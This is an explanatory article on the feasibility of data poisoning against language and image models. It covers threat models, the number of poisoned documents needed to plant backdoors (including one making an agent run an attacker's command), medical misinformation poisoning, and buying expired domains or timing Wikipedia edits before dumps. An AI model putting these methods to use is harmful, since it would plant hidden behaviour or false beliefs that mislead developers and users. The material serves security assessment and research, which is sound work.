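# Can real attackers control enough training data to poison an AI model? Access, cost and motive

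## What poisoning research assumes an attacker can do

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as they want. Each planted or altered example is a poison sample. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data made up of poison samples, counted in documents, images or tokens (the units of text a language model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word). NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

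Data poisoning attacks a model during training, through the data it learns from. Prompt injection instead puts hostile text in front of a model already in use, and model poisoning changes the model's parameters directly. Most papers on data poisoning assume the attacker controls some of the training data. Whether an outsider could get that control depends on where the data comes from.

### How data reaches a model

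A language model learns in stages, and different people can touch the data at each one.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed a common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, so their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, needed 260 billion tokens. Developers take text from the web because nobody writes that much to order. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

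Large image datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B lists five billion, each pointing to an image and paired with a caption. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the maintainers of such lists don't distribute the images for reasons of storage, privacy or copyright. Anyone training on the list downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the maintainers looked at them. Wikipedia and Common Crawl instead publish snapshots, which are copies of the content as it was when the snapshot tool reached it.

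Crawled pages then go through a curation pipeline, which someone who posts text on the web does not control. Graf and colleagues rebuilt much of the pipeline behind Dolma 3. It extracts plain text from each page and removes menus and other boilerplate. Rules then filter out pages from blocklisted sites and pages with unusual lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. A classifier keeps only text that it rates as more than 65% likely to be English. A second classifier scores quality against a threshold that depends on the topic, and a last step removes duplicate documents.

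The developer next fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations usually collect these examples through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities, and have trouble vetting them. The developer then uses preference data: people compare model answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Contributors supply the data at both stages, so an attacker has to become a contributor, bribe one, or break in.

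The last source is users, if the developer trains on their ratings or conversations. Older systems already retrain on data collected during use. Operators of industrial plants, for example, often retrain their attack detectors on signals recorded during normal operation, and NIST describes how an attacker who imitates faulty sensors while those signals are being recorded can teach the detector to overlook a real attack later.

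### What the attacker is after

The crudest aim is to degrade the model's overall performance. In an early case that NIST describes, researchers gave a spam filter training emails that were marked as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to reject real messages. Developers usually notice this kind of damage because it lowers the accuracy they routinely measure.

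A targeted attack causes one error without changing the model's other outputs. Carlini and colleagues simulated one that made an image safety filter flag a particular picture as unsafe.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Souly and colleagues trained language models to write normal text until a trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. A developer who does not know the trigger can test such a model at length and find nothing wrong.

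Belief manipulation needs no trigger. Graf and colleagues mixed short passages favouring one of two rival companies (Boeing and Airbus were one pair) into pretraining data, then checked whether the model gave higher probability to statements favouring that company. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on fine-tuning, covers a related but narrower attack, in which the model includes the attacker's chosen content in answers to one kind of task and behaves normally on everything else.

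The attacker's aim changes how much access they need. A backdoor works only if the trigger later appears in the model's input, so the attacker needs access at two different times. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 6.6% said that third parties could access their training data, and only 4.7% said that third parties could access both the training data and the deployed model's inputs. Anyone can type a trigger into a public chatbot, but for a model that runs inside a factory, access to the inputs may well be harder to get than access to the training data.

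### The attacker who already has the data

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, propose a new way of building backdoors in image classifiers, and their threat model is a fair specimen of how the field writes these things. The clean training set holds n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an image and its label. The adversary "has poisoning access to a fraction" ρ of them. The attacker draws a random subset I of size

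|I| = ⌊ρn⌋

and replaces every pair in it:

(xᵢ, yᵢ) → (xᵢ + η(xᵢ), t)

Here η(xᵢ) is a faint trigger pattern that changes no pixel by more than a small amount ε, and t is the class the attacker wants the model to output. With 60,000 images and ρ = 0.01, the attacker alters 600 images and relabels all of them. The victim then trains the model as usual. The attacker cannot change the training procedure, the architecture or the finished model.

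Those limits do constrain an attacker, but the threat model doesn't explain how anyone would gain access to the 600 entries. Their random selection makes this harder to picture, because buying a website gives an attacker control only of the images on that site. An attacker who can rewrite 600 randomly scattered entries, including their labels, effectively has write access to the dataset.

Other recent papers also assume the attacker has access to training data, with varying amounts of explanation. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) assumes the attacker controls a significant fraction of the training points. Its one-sentence justification is that training data often comes from sensors and connected equipment, which an attacker can compromise. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a defence paper, uses the threat model of *PoisonForge*, in which the attacker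 adds a small number of instruction–answer pairs. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) includes "assuming attacker access to the training set" in its definition of data poisoning.

Defenders, at least, have good reasons to write threat models this way. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) compute provable limits on the harm that any poisoning attack could do to a small model. They assume an adversary who knows the data, the architecture and the parameters at every training step, so their guarantee also covers every less informed adversary with the same budget. But readers can mistake a conditional result for a forecast. It may be true that an attacker with 1% of the data can ruin a classifier, even if no attacker can reach that classifier's data.

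Studies have also often assumed that the attacker can alter a large fraction of the training data. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier literature review in which 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 fell in the same 10–30% range. In their own survey, 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to the training data. That figure somewhat overstates the protection, because although 47.1% of this group used no public data, 10% drew more than three quarters of their training data from public sources. Companies tended to use a lot of public data or none, so the middle range that researchers had studied most was the least common in practice. The survey ran from April to July 2023, and a third of the respondents worked at firms with fewer than 50 employees. It probably describes ordinary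 industrial machine learning much better than a laboratory that pretrains on the web.

Even a small percentage of pretraining data is a lot of text for an attacker to supply. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier work assumed the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, and the amount grows with model size. They instead tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents and found that 250 were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tried.

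In a 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues complained that a vast literature "first presumes an adversary can modify a training dataset" and only then asks how much damage follows, whether the poisoning can stay hidden, how to defend against it and how to defeat the defences. Hundreds of papers already dealt with those questions, so Carlini and colleagues asked whether an adversary can actually poison a dataset. They suggested that the neglect of this question might help explain why they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. In the slides of a talk with the same title as the paper, Carlini contrasted some 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning with almost no "real" attacks.

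They concluded that attackers could control enough training data by buying expired web domains (about $60 for 0.01% of some image datasets) and timing Wikipedia edits well. Graf and colleagues accept this but think it leaves most of the problem open. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and the earlier work did not examine whether poison samples survive the curation pipeline. This objection seems right for language models, because web pages go through a good deal of filtering before they enter a training set.

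### What the word "fraction" hides

Two attackers who both "control 0.1% of the data" can have very different abilities. The threat models above make different assumptions about most of those abilities.

| Threat model | What the attacker does | What stays out of reach | How much gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Alters images picked at random, and their labels | Training procedure and model | Exactly the fraction ρ |
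| Sosnin and colleagues | Alters or replaces samples, labels or both | Everything except the data, though the attacker sees it all | Any number up to a fixed limit |
| *PoisonForge* | Adds instruction–answer pairs | Base model, training algorithm, order of the data | A small fixed number |
| Carlini and colleagues | Changes what listed web pages contain | Captions and the list itself | Whatever the captured pages hold |
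| Graf and colleagues | Adds text to pages that other people own | Choice of pages, filters, training | An expected number only |

Adding samples is generally easier than changing existing ones. Anyone can publish a new page, but altering an old one requires control of the site, edit access or a break-in. Comments fall in between, because the commenter adds text to a document somebody else wrote. Graf and colleagues' injected passages averaged 37.5 words. When one is added to a long page, the whole document counts as poisoned even though nearly all its tokens are clean, so an attack's poisoning rate can look far higher in documents than in tokens.

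An attacker may control training content but not its labels, or the reverse. Someone who buys an expired domain can replace the image but cannot change its caption in the published list. NIST gives the example of malware classifiers, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the labels. Attackers who cannot change labels typically need more poison samples, and NIST considers such attacks more realistic. A dishonest labeller can mark a picture of a cat as a dog but cannot choose the picture. The distinction mostly disappears in pretraining text because it has no separate labels.

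How much the attacker knows varies just as widely. An attacker on a LAION-style dataset can read the full list of addresses before spending anything. In Graf and colleagues' threat model, the attacker doesn't know which pages the crawler will visit but can run published filtering tools on their own text beforehand. An outsider has to guess even more when a company keeps its sources and filters private.

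Timing can refer to when a crawler or snapshot captures a page, or to when the model is trained on the poison samples. The time of capture matters a great deal on a site like Wikipedia, where volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. No outsider on the open web can choose when the samples appear in training, but that may not matter much. Souly and colleagues varied how often poisoned batches appeared and how densely the poison was packed into them. Neither had much effect on whether the model learned the backdoor, except that very dense batches required more poison samples in total.

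On the open web, an attacker can plan for an expected number of poison samples but can't guarantee an exact one. If each attempt has probability p of ending up in the final training set, an attacker who wants n samples has to make about n/p attempts. If p were 0.1%, 250,000 attempts would yield 250 samples on average, and if the attempts were independent, the result would nearly always be within about 50 of that. But they are unlikely to be independent, because pages on one platform share a layout and a crawling policy. A single change by the platform or the developer could remove thousands of attempts at once. An attacker who needs to be confident of success has to spread attempts across platforms or make more than n/p of them, and both cost money.

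### Five questions

Someone assessing a particular training pipeline can break "what if an attacker controlled 1% of the training data?" into five questions, with each answer used in the next.

1. How much poisoned data does the attack need, given its aim and the training stage?
2. By which route could it get in: pages that a dataset already lists, new text on the web, paid or volunteer contributors, or a break-in at a supplier?
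3. How much of it survives filtering and later training?
4. What does the whole attempt cost, including the attempts that fail?
5. Who would pay that? Grosse and colleagues argue that attackers weigh costs against benefits like anyone else, so a feasible attack with no buyer, or with a cheaper substitute, may never happen.

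## How much poisoned data an attack needs

Researchers have measured how much poisoned data an attack needs either as a share of the training data or as a number of poison samples. The choice of measure hardly matters for a small dataset, but for a very large one it can change the estimate from a few hundred documents to several million. An assessor therefore has to decide which measure applies before asking how the documents would get into the training data.

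### Early results in percentages

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first test of whether poisoned pretraining data still affects a model after post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that turn it into a chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. They trained a separate set of models for each attack. One backdoor made the model output gibberish, another made it repeat its own prompt, and a third aimed to make it comply with harmful requests. They also tried to manipulate the model's beliefs with chats that, for example, recommended one brand of printer over its rival or claimed that California is larger than Texas.

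After post-training, the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues defined persistence as a measurable difference from a clean model, which is a weaker standard than being useful to an attacker. Prompt repetition and belief manipulation also persisted by this definition. Safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests, although the trigger still tended to turn the output into nonsense. For the gibberish attack alone, they trained further models at poisoning rates down to 0.0001%, and the lowest rate that clearly worked was 0.001%.

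Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested poisoning with medical misinformation and no trigger. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to write fake medical articles and mixed them into The Pile, a public text dataset. Six of their poisoned models had 1.3 billion parameters and were each trained on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% came from the fake articles. The researchers had the models complete prompts such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment", and read hundreds of the completions to judge whether they could harm a patient.

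Other writers usually repeat a result from a much smaller dose. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the finding that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation took 2,000 articles and raised harmful content by 4.8%. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that just over 7% of answers were harmful at this dose. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the poisoned models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

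Text of this kind costs very little to produce. Alber and colleagues paid less than $100 for 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens, or about 30 million tokens. That price covers only the writing, not publishing the articles or getting them into a training set. In a passage that Kowatek quotes, they also estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and that these would also cost less than $100 to write.

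That estimate applies the 0.001% from the smaller model to a corpus 20 times larger, though the experiments give no particular reason to do so. Zhang and colleagues trained every model size on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant the same 100 million tokens of poison. Their results are equally consistent with an attacker needing a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed amount.

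### The case for a fixed number

To tell these rules apart, Souly and colleagues varied the dataset size while keeping the number of poisoned documents the same. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each version, which made 72 models.

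Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. To test a model, the researchers added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured how much the perplexity of its output rose. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text, and gibberish scores very high. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. When the training data included 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

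The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, yet 250 documents were enough to backdoor both. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after a similar number of poison samples. Souly and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, which is that extra clean text dilutes the poison but larger models offset this by learning from fewer examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also worked about as well when they halved or doubled the clean text for a model of fixed size.

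They repeated the test with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. Starting from the copy saved halfway through, they continued training on mixtures with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. At a low rate, the model needed more training to see enough of them.

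They then gave fully poisoned batches to copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of its original training. All three reached a high success rate within four batches, although the last copy had been trained on about 300 billion tokens of clean text, four times as much as the first. Four batches hold about 4,000 samples, so 250 is not a universal figure, even for simple behaviours. Part of the gap may come from packing the poison so densely. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and four batches provide only four updates.

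Fine-tuning showed the same pattern with smaller numbers. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on how many poison samples the backdoor needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. There, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poison samples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is between 5% and 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

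The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, mattered more than dataset size. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of 16, the number of poison samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 in datasets of 1,000 examples. The developer chooses the learning rate, and an attacker will usually have to guess it.

They also fitted formulas to these results. For Llama, with β poison samples in a dataset of n examples, the formula is

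success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero and n raised to that power approaches 1, so the size of the dataset matters less and less. For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poison samples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The required number rises only as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. This general shape is more reliable than the exact values. The matching formula for GPT-3.5-turbo gives 32 to 37 samples for 80% success, well below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs. Souly and colleagues also warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation.

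### Converting between shares and counts

The poisoned documents in the 72 pretraining runs averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. Poisoning 0.1% of the same corpus would take about 155,000 such documents. The gap between these two document counts grows with the size of the corpus. The last row shows the gap for 15 trillion tokens, which is closer to the size of commercial training runs.

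| Corpus | 0.1% of tokens | 0.001% of tokens | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | about 60,000 documents | about 600 documents | 0.00042% |
| 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 documents | about 1,550 documents | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens | about 8.9 million documents | about 89,000 documents | 0.0000028% |

If an attack needs 0.1% of the data, the attacker has to get nearly nine million documents past the filters of the largest corpus, which few could manage. If an attack needs 250 documents regardless of corpus size, a larger corpus helps the attacker because it includes more pages that outsiders can write on.

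The two sets of experiments on the gibberish backdoor agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Both put the threshold between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, the attack clearly worked with 1 million tokens, or 0.001% of the data, but did not clearly work at the next rate down, 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues found that the attack failed with 100 documents, about 168,000 tokens, and succeeded with 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues used shorter samples and measured success after post-training.

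Depending on the rule used, the estimate for Llama 2 is 40,000 or 2,000 fake articles. Writing either number of articles costs less than $100, so the cost of the text does little to limit the attack. The difference matters when the attacker has to place the articles where a crawler will collect them and a filter will keep them.

### Harder behaviours

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy because any nonsensical output counts as success. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of backdoors and leave open whether more complex ones need more data.

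Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a harder attack. They targeted an agent that operates a computer through typed commands, using a backdoor that made it issue a command of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. Each model then went through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data. The largest model produced the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that could appear on the victim's own machine, compared with only 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so a single attempt succeeds less often.

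When they lowered the rate for the rare-string trigger, success fell steeply. In a series with a single random seed, it went from 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%, a slight final rise that they attribute to noise. The lowest rate still meant 2,500 documents and about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 tokens that reliably taught models of up to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish. An assessor worried about this kind of agent should not use 250 documents as the requirement. These low-rate runs tested only the rare-string trigger, which is the weaker one, so the file-path trigger might need much less than 0.1%.

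How the attacker writes the samples can matter as much as how many there are. With the same 0.1% poisoning rate and file-path trigger, samples that stated the association in ordinary prose had a 92.7% success rate, while samples that imitated conversations had a 3.2% success rate. A published minimum therefore applies only to the sample style and behaviour tested, and a better design could lower it.

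There is another reason to doubt that the fixed number applies to belief manipulation. An invented trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it there. Misinformation about vaccines, by contrast, has to compete with accurate text about vaccines, and a larger corpus normally contains more of that text. The amount of poisoned data needed may therefore grow with the amount of clean text on the subject, which would make obscure subjects easier to attack than popular ones. Alber and colleagues counted how often medical terms occur in The Pile and found that common terms related to depression and strokes were among the most frequent, and specific medication names among the rarest. Their 0.001% result alone can't establish whether the amount needed follows those counts, but that seems a better guess for belief manipulation than a constant.

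Some fine-tuning results also suggest that an attack's success depends on the clean data, not just the number of poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which poisoned examples taught a model a persona. Adding clean examples to a fixed set of 600 poisoned ones could make the persona appear more often. When the researchers held the dataset at 5,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares. When the clean examples were general instruction data, the model almost never showed the persona.

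*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes another fine-tuning attack, this one on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its success rate on the target task rose from zero with clean data to over 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 2% would be 200 poisoned samples, somewhat more than the language-switching backdoor needed in GPT-3.5-turbo. But we can't tell from a single dataset size whether success depends on the percentage of poisoned samples or their number, and many fine-tuning studies report only the percentage.

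### Larger models and longer training

The largest models in the fixed-number experiments had 13 billion parameters. Applying the result to a commercial model requires assuming that it holds for larger models and for models trained on much more text per parameter.

The assumption about size has some support, since larger models seem, if anything, easier to poison with a given amount of data. In Hu and colleagues' runs, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew, with the same poison and the same amount of clean text. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating attack, but found no clear pattern for the other attacks.

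The evidence is weaker for models trained on much more text per parameter. Souly and colleagues used no more than about 40 tokens per parameter in their full pretraining runs, and the last Pythia copy had been trained on about 43. A model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses nearly 1,900 per parameter.

Longer training also spaces the poison samples further apart. If 250 documents are spread evenly over 260 billion tokens, they are about a billion tokens apart. Over 15 trillion tokens, they are 60 billion apart, which leaves far more clean training between them to weaken the effect of each one. Clean training does erode backdoors. After Souly and colleagues stopped poisoning Pythia, training on at least 1,700 more batches of clean text, or about 3.6 billion tokens, slowly reduced the success of the language-switching backdoor. How fast it faded depended on how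 they had mixed in the poison. A fixed number of samples could therefore stop working once the gaps become long enough, but this is only a conjecture, and the experiments up to 260 billion tokens show no sign of it.

Post-training adds another uncertainty, because the 72 models never went through it. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. For a backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor without removing it. This test favours the defender somewhat, because the examples directly countered the planted behaviour. Developers train directly against harmful answers, but they have less reason to train against an odd behaviour nobody has thought of.

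In other studies, the effect of post-training depends heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned, but their backdoor for harmful requests failed even at 0.1%. Preference training and reinforcement learning barely weakened the file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. Larger models may even be harder to affect with belief manipulation, since Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning left about 40% of the shift in beliefs in their smallest model but under 15% in their largest two. The figure of 250 documents is therefore best read as enough to plant a simple backdoor during pretraining, but not necessarily enough for the backdoor to survive post-training.

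### Falling short and overshooting

An attacker who plants a backdoor only needs to get more than a minimum number of poisoned documents into the training data. In the pretraining runs, 100 documents failed while 250 and 500 both worked, so the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250. Someone who posts text on the open web can only estimate how many poisoned documents will be included, but can aim well above the threshold to allow for those that are not.

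The effect of belief manipulation seems to grow with the amount of poison. In the smallest model Graf and colleagues trained, the base version shifted by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of tokens were poison and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. An attacker who falls short therefore still gets a partial effect and has a reason to keep adding poison.

Using more poisoned data than necessary rarely changes a model's ordinary performance enough to reveal the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Zhang and colleagues also could not distinguish models with the gibberish backdoor from clean ones by output quality when the trigger was absent.

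A more sensitive measurement does pick up heavy poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained clean and poisoned models that matched in everything else and compared their perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poisoning rate, they define the damage as

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

and find that it roughly follows Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that if the training objective varied smoothly with ε around the clean model's optimum, a would normally be 2, because small movements away from an optimum have no first-order effect on the loss. Ten times less poison would then do a hundred times less damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so that simple rule fails for real language models. They deliberately used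 higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do, and their curve may not extend down to a few hundred documents. A developer would also need a matched clean model for comparison, which at full scale means paying for a second training run.

Adding poison samples makes an attack easier to detect in the dataset itself. Suppose a reviewer reads documents at random and can recognise a poison sample on sight. If 0.1% of documents are poisoned, reading about 3,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 250 poisoned documents, and clean documents are of similar length, the reviewer would have to read about 1.9 million for the same chance. Doubling the poison to 500 documents reduces this only to about 930,000, so adding extra samples in case some are lost makes the attack little easier to detect. A small fine-tuning set is much harder to poison unnoticed.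 If 90 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, the same reviewer needs to read only 32.

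## Taking over web pages that datasets already list

An attacker who posts new text on the web can't be sure that a crawler will find it or that a developer will keep it. Taking over a page that a dataset already lists removes much of that uncertainty. Carlini and colleagues studied two ways to do this, mostly with data from 2021 to 2023.

In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes what a listed address serves after the maintainers compile the list and before others download from it. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot, so the snapshot keeps the edit even if someone soon reverts it. Training sets have grown and some maintainers have added protections since the original figures were published, so those figures need correcting before anyone applies them to a pipeline in 2026.

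### Buying lapsed domains

The images in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, which is one reason its maintainers publish only a list of image addresses and captions. The addresses and captions stay fixed, but whoever controls a listed domain can change what that domain serves at any time.

People lease domain names for short terms. If the holder stops paying, anyone can buy the name and answer requests for every address under it. Criminals have bought the lapsed domains of defunct banks and of widely used software libraries to steal data or spread malware. A buyer who wants to poison a dataset doesn't need to know when people will download it, because every later download fetches whatever the buyer serves from those addresses.

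In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names held by resellers, who are slow and expensive to buy from. They later added three datasets released in 2023. The table shows seven of the thirteen. The buyable shares are minimums, and the last column multiplies each share by the dataset's size.

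| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images that buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | about 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | about 600 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 750,000 |
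| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | about 230,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | 0.01% | about 35,000 |

Older datasets generally have a larger percentage of their images exposed, because more of their domains have had time to lapse. But newer datasets are so much larger that a smaller percentage contains far more images. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, Carlini and colleagues found 0.1% of its images on expired domains that cost less than $1,000. The maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the images, and some of the earliest domains had lapsed in the meantime.

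Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for $60 a year or less. In the caption to their cost graph, they claim only that this is "often" true. The estimate seems firmest for LAION-400M and COYO-700M, the two datasets they name in their summary. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images.

### Who still downloads the images, and what a model learns from them

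Split-view poisoning can't affect copies of a dataset made before the attacker bought the domain. To find out how many people still download from these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of the original ten datasets and logged the requests for a year. They served only error messages, so they didn't poison anyone's download.

The researchers' server received about 15 million requests a month, including many from ordinary web crawlers. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if a single internet address fetched at least 90% of the images they controlled, including at least one from each of the six domains. At least half of that visitor's requests also had to be for that dataset. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. This is probably an undercount, because someone who spread a download over several machines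 would not be counted. Nobody can tell from the logs how many of these visitors went on to train a model that anyone uses.

People rarely download every image from datasets that list billions of them. They mostly use smaller selections, such as LAION-Aesthetics, whose images come almost entirely from LAION-2B-en. An attacker who buys a domain listed in the original dataset can therefore affect a developer who has only used a selection from it.

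Carlini and colleagues also tested whether buying domains gives an attacker enough control to change a model. They trained an image–text model, which learns to match pictures with captions, on LAION-400M. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) that had suitable captions and were hosted on domains an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total. The attack made the model put a particular picture in the wrong category about 60% of the time, and made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

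Earlier poisoning work on this kind of model used a dataset of 3 million images and let the attacker write the captions. In this test, the dataset was over 100 times larger and the attacker couldn't change the captions. The attacks needed less than 1% of the images that $1,000 would buy, so a real attacker would be limited less by the number of images than by finding enough existing captions that suit the purpose. The test covered only attacks that change how the model handles a chosen picture, so it doesn't show that buying domains is enough to create a backdoor that works on any image.

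Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already used this route, and found none.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids automated crawling of its live site and instead offers regular snapshots, called dumps. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, Wikipedia made a dump of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several jobs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in numerical order, and the whole dump took nearly a day.

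Each job worked at a steady pace that changed little from one dump to the next, and Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, published the starting times. Carlini and colleagues used the public edit history to work out when an earlier dump had reached each article. They could then predict when the next dump would reach it, usually to within about 30 minutes.

They also needed to know how long a malicious edit lasts. Making such edits would have been unethical, so they went through every edit from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversals by the phrases editors use when undoing a change. About 35% of reversals came more than 30 minutes after the preceding edit, and about 32% came more than an hour after. These figures leave out edits that nobody reverted, so a subtle change may well last longer.

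An attempt can fail because the edit comes too late for the snapshot or because someone reverts it before the snapshot. For each article, the estimated chance of success is

(1 if the edit comes before the snapshot, otherwise 0) × (1 − chance of reversal before the snapshot)

and the overall estimate is the average across all articles. The exact time of each snapshot was unknown, so Carlini and colleagues used the earliest possible time in the first factor and the latest possible time in the second. Both choices push the result down. With the best timing, it came to 6.5%.

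To get poisoned versions of 6.5% of articles into a dump, an attacker would have to edit every Wikipedia article, millions of them, within about a day. Carlini and colleagues expect limits on editing and bans on internet addresses to keep real attacks well below this figure. Their estimate also assumes the best timing, which they picked with hindsight. On the other hand, it assumes only one attempt per article, whereas a real attacker could try again after a reversal or concentrate on pages that few people watch.

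The 6.5% is more useful as the chance that one attempted injection ends up in the data. At that rate, an attacker would need to make about 3,800 edits to randomly chosen articles to get 250 poisoned articles into a dump. One person could not make that many edits by hand in a day, and an automated campaign of that size would probably attract attention.

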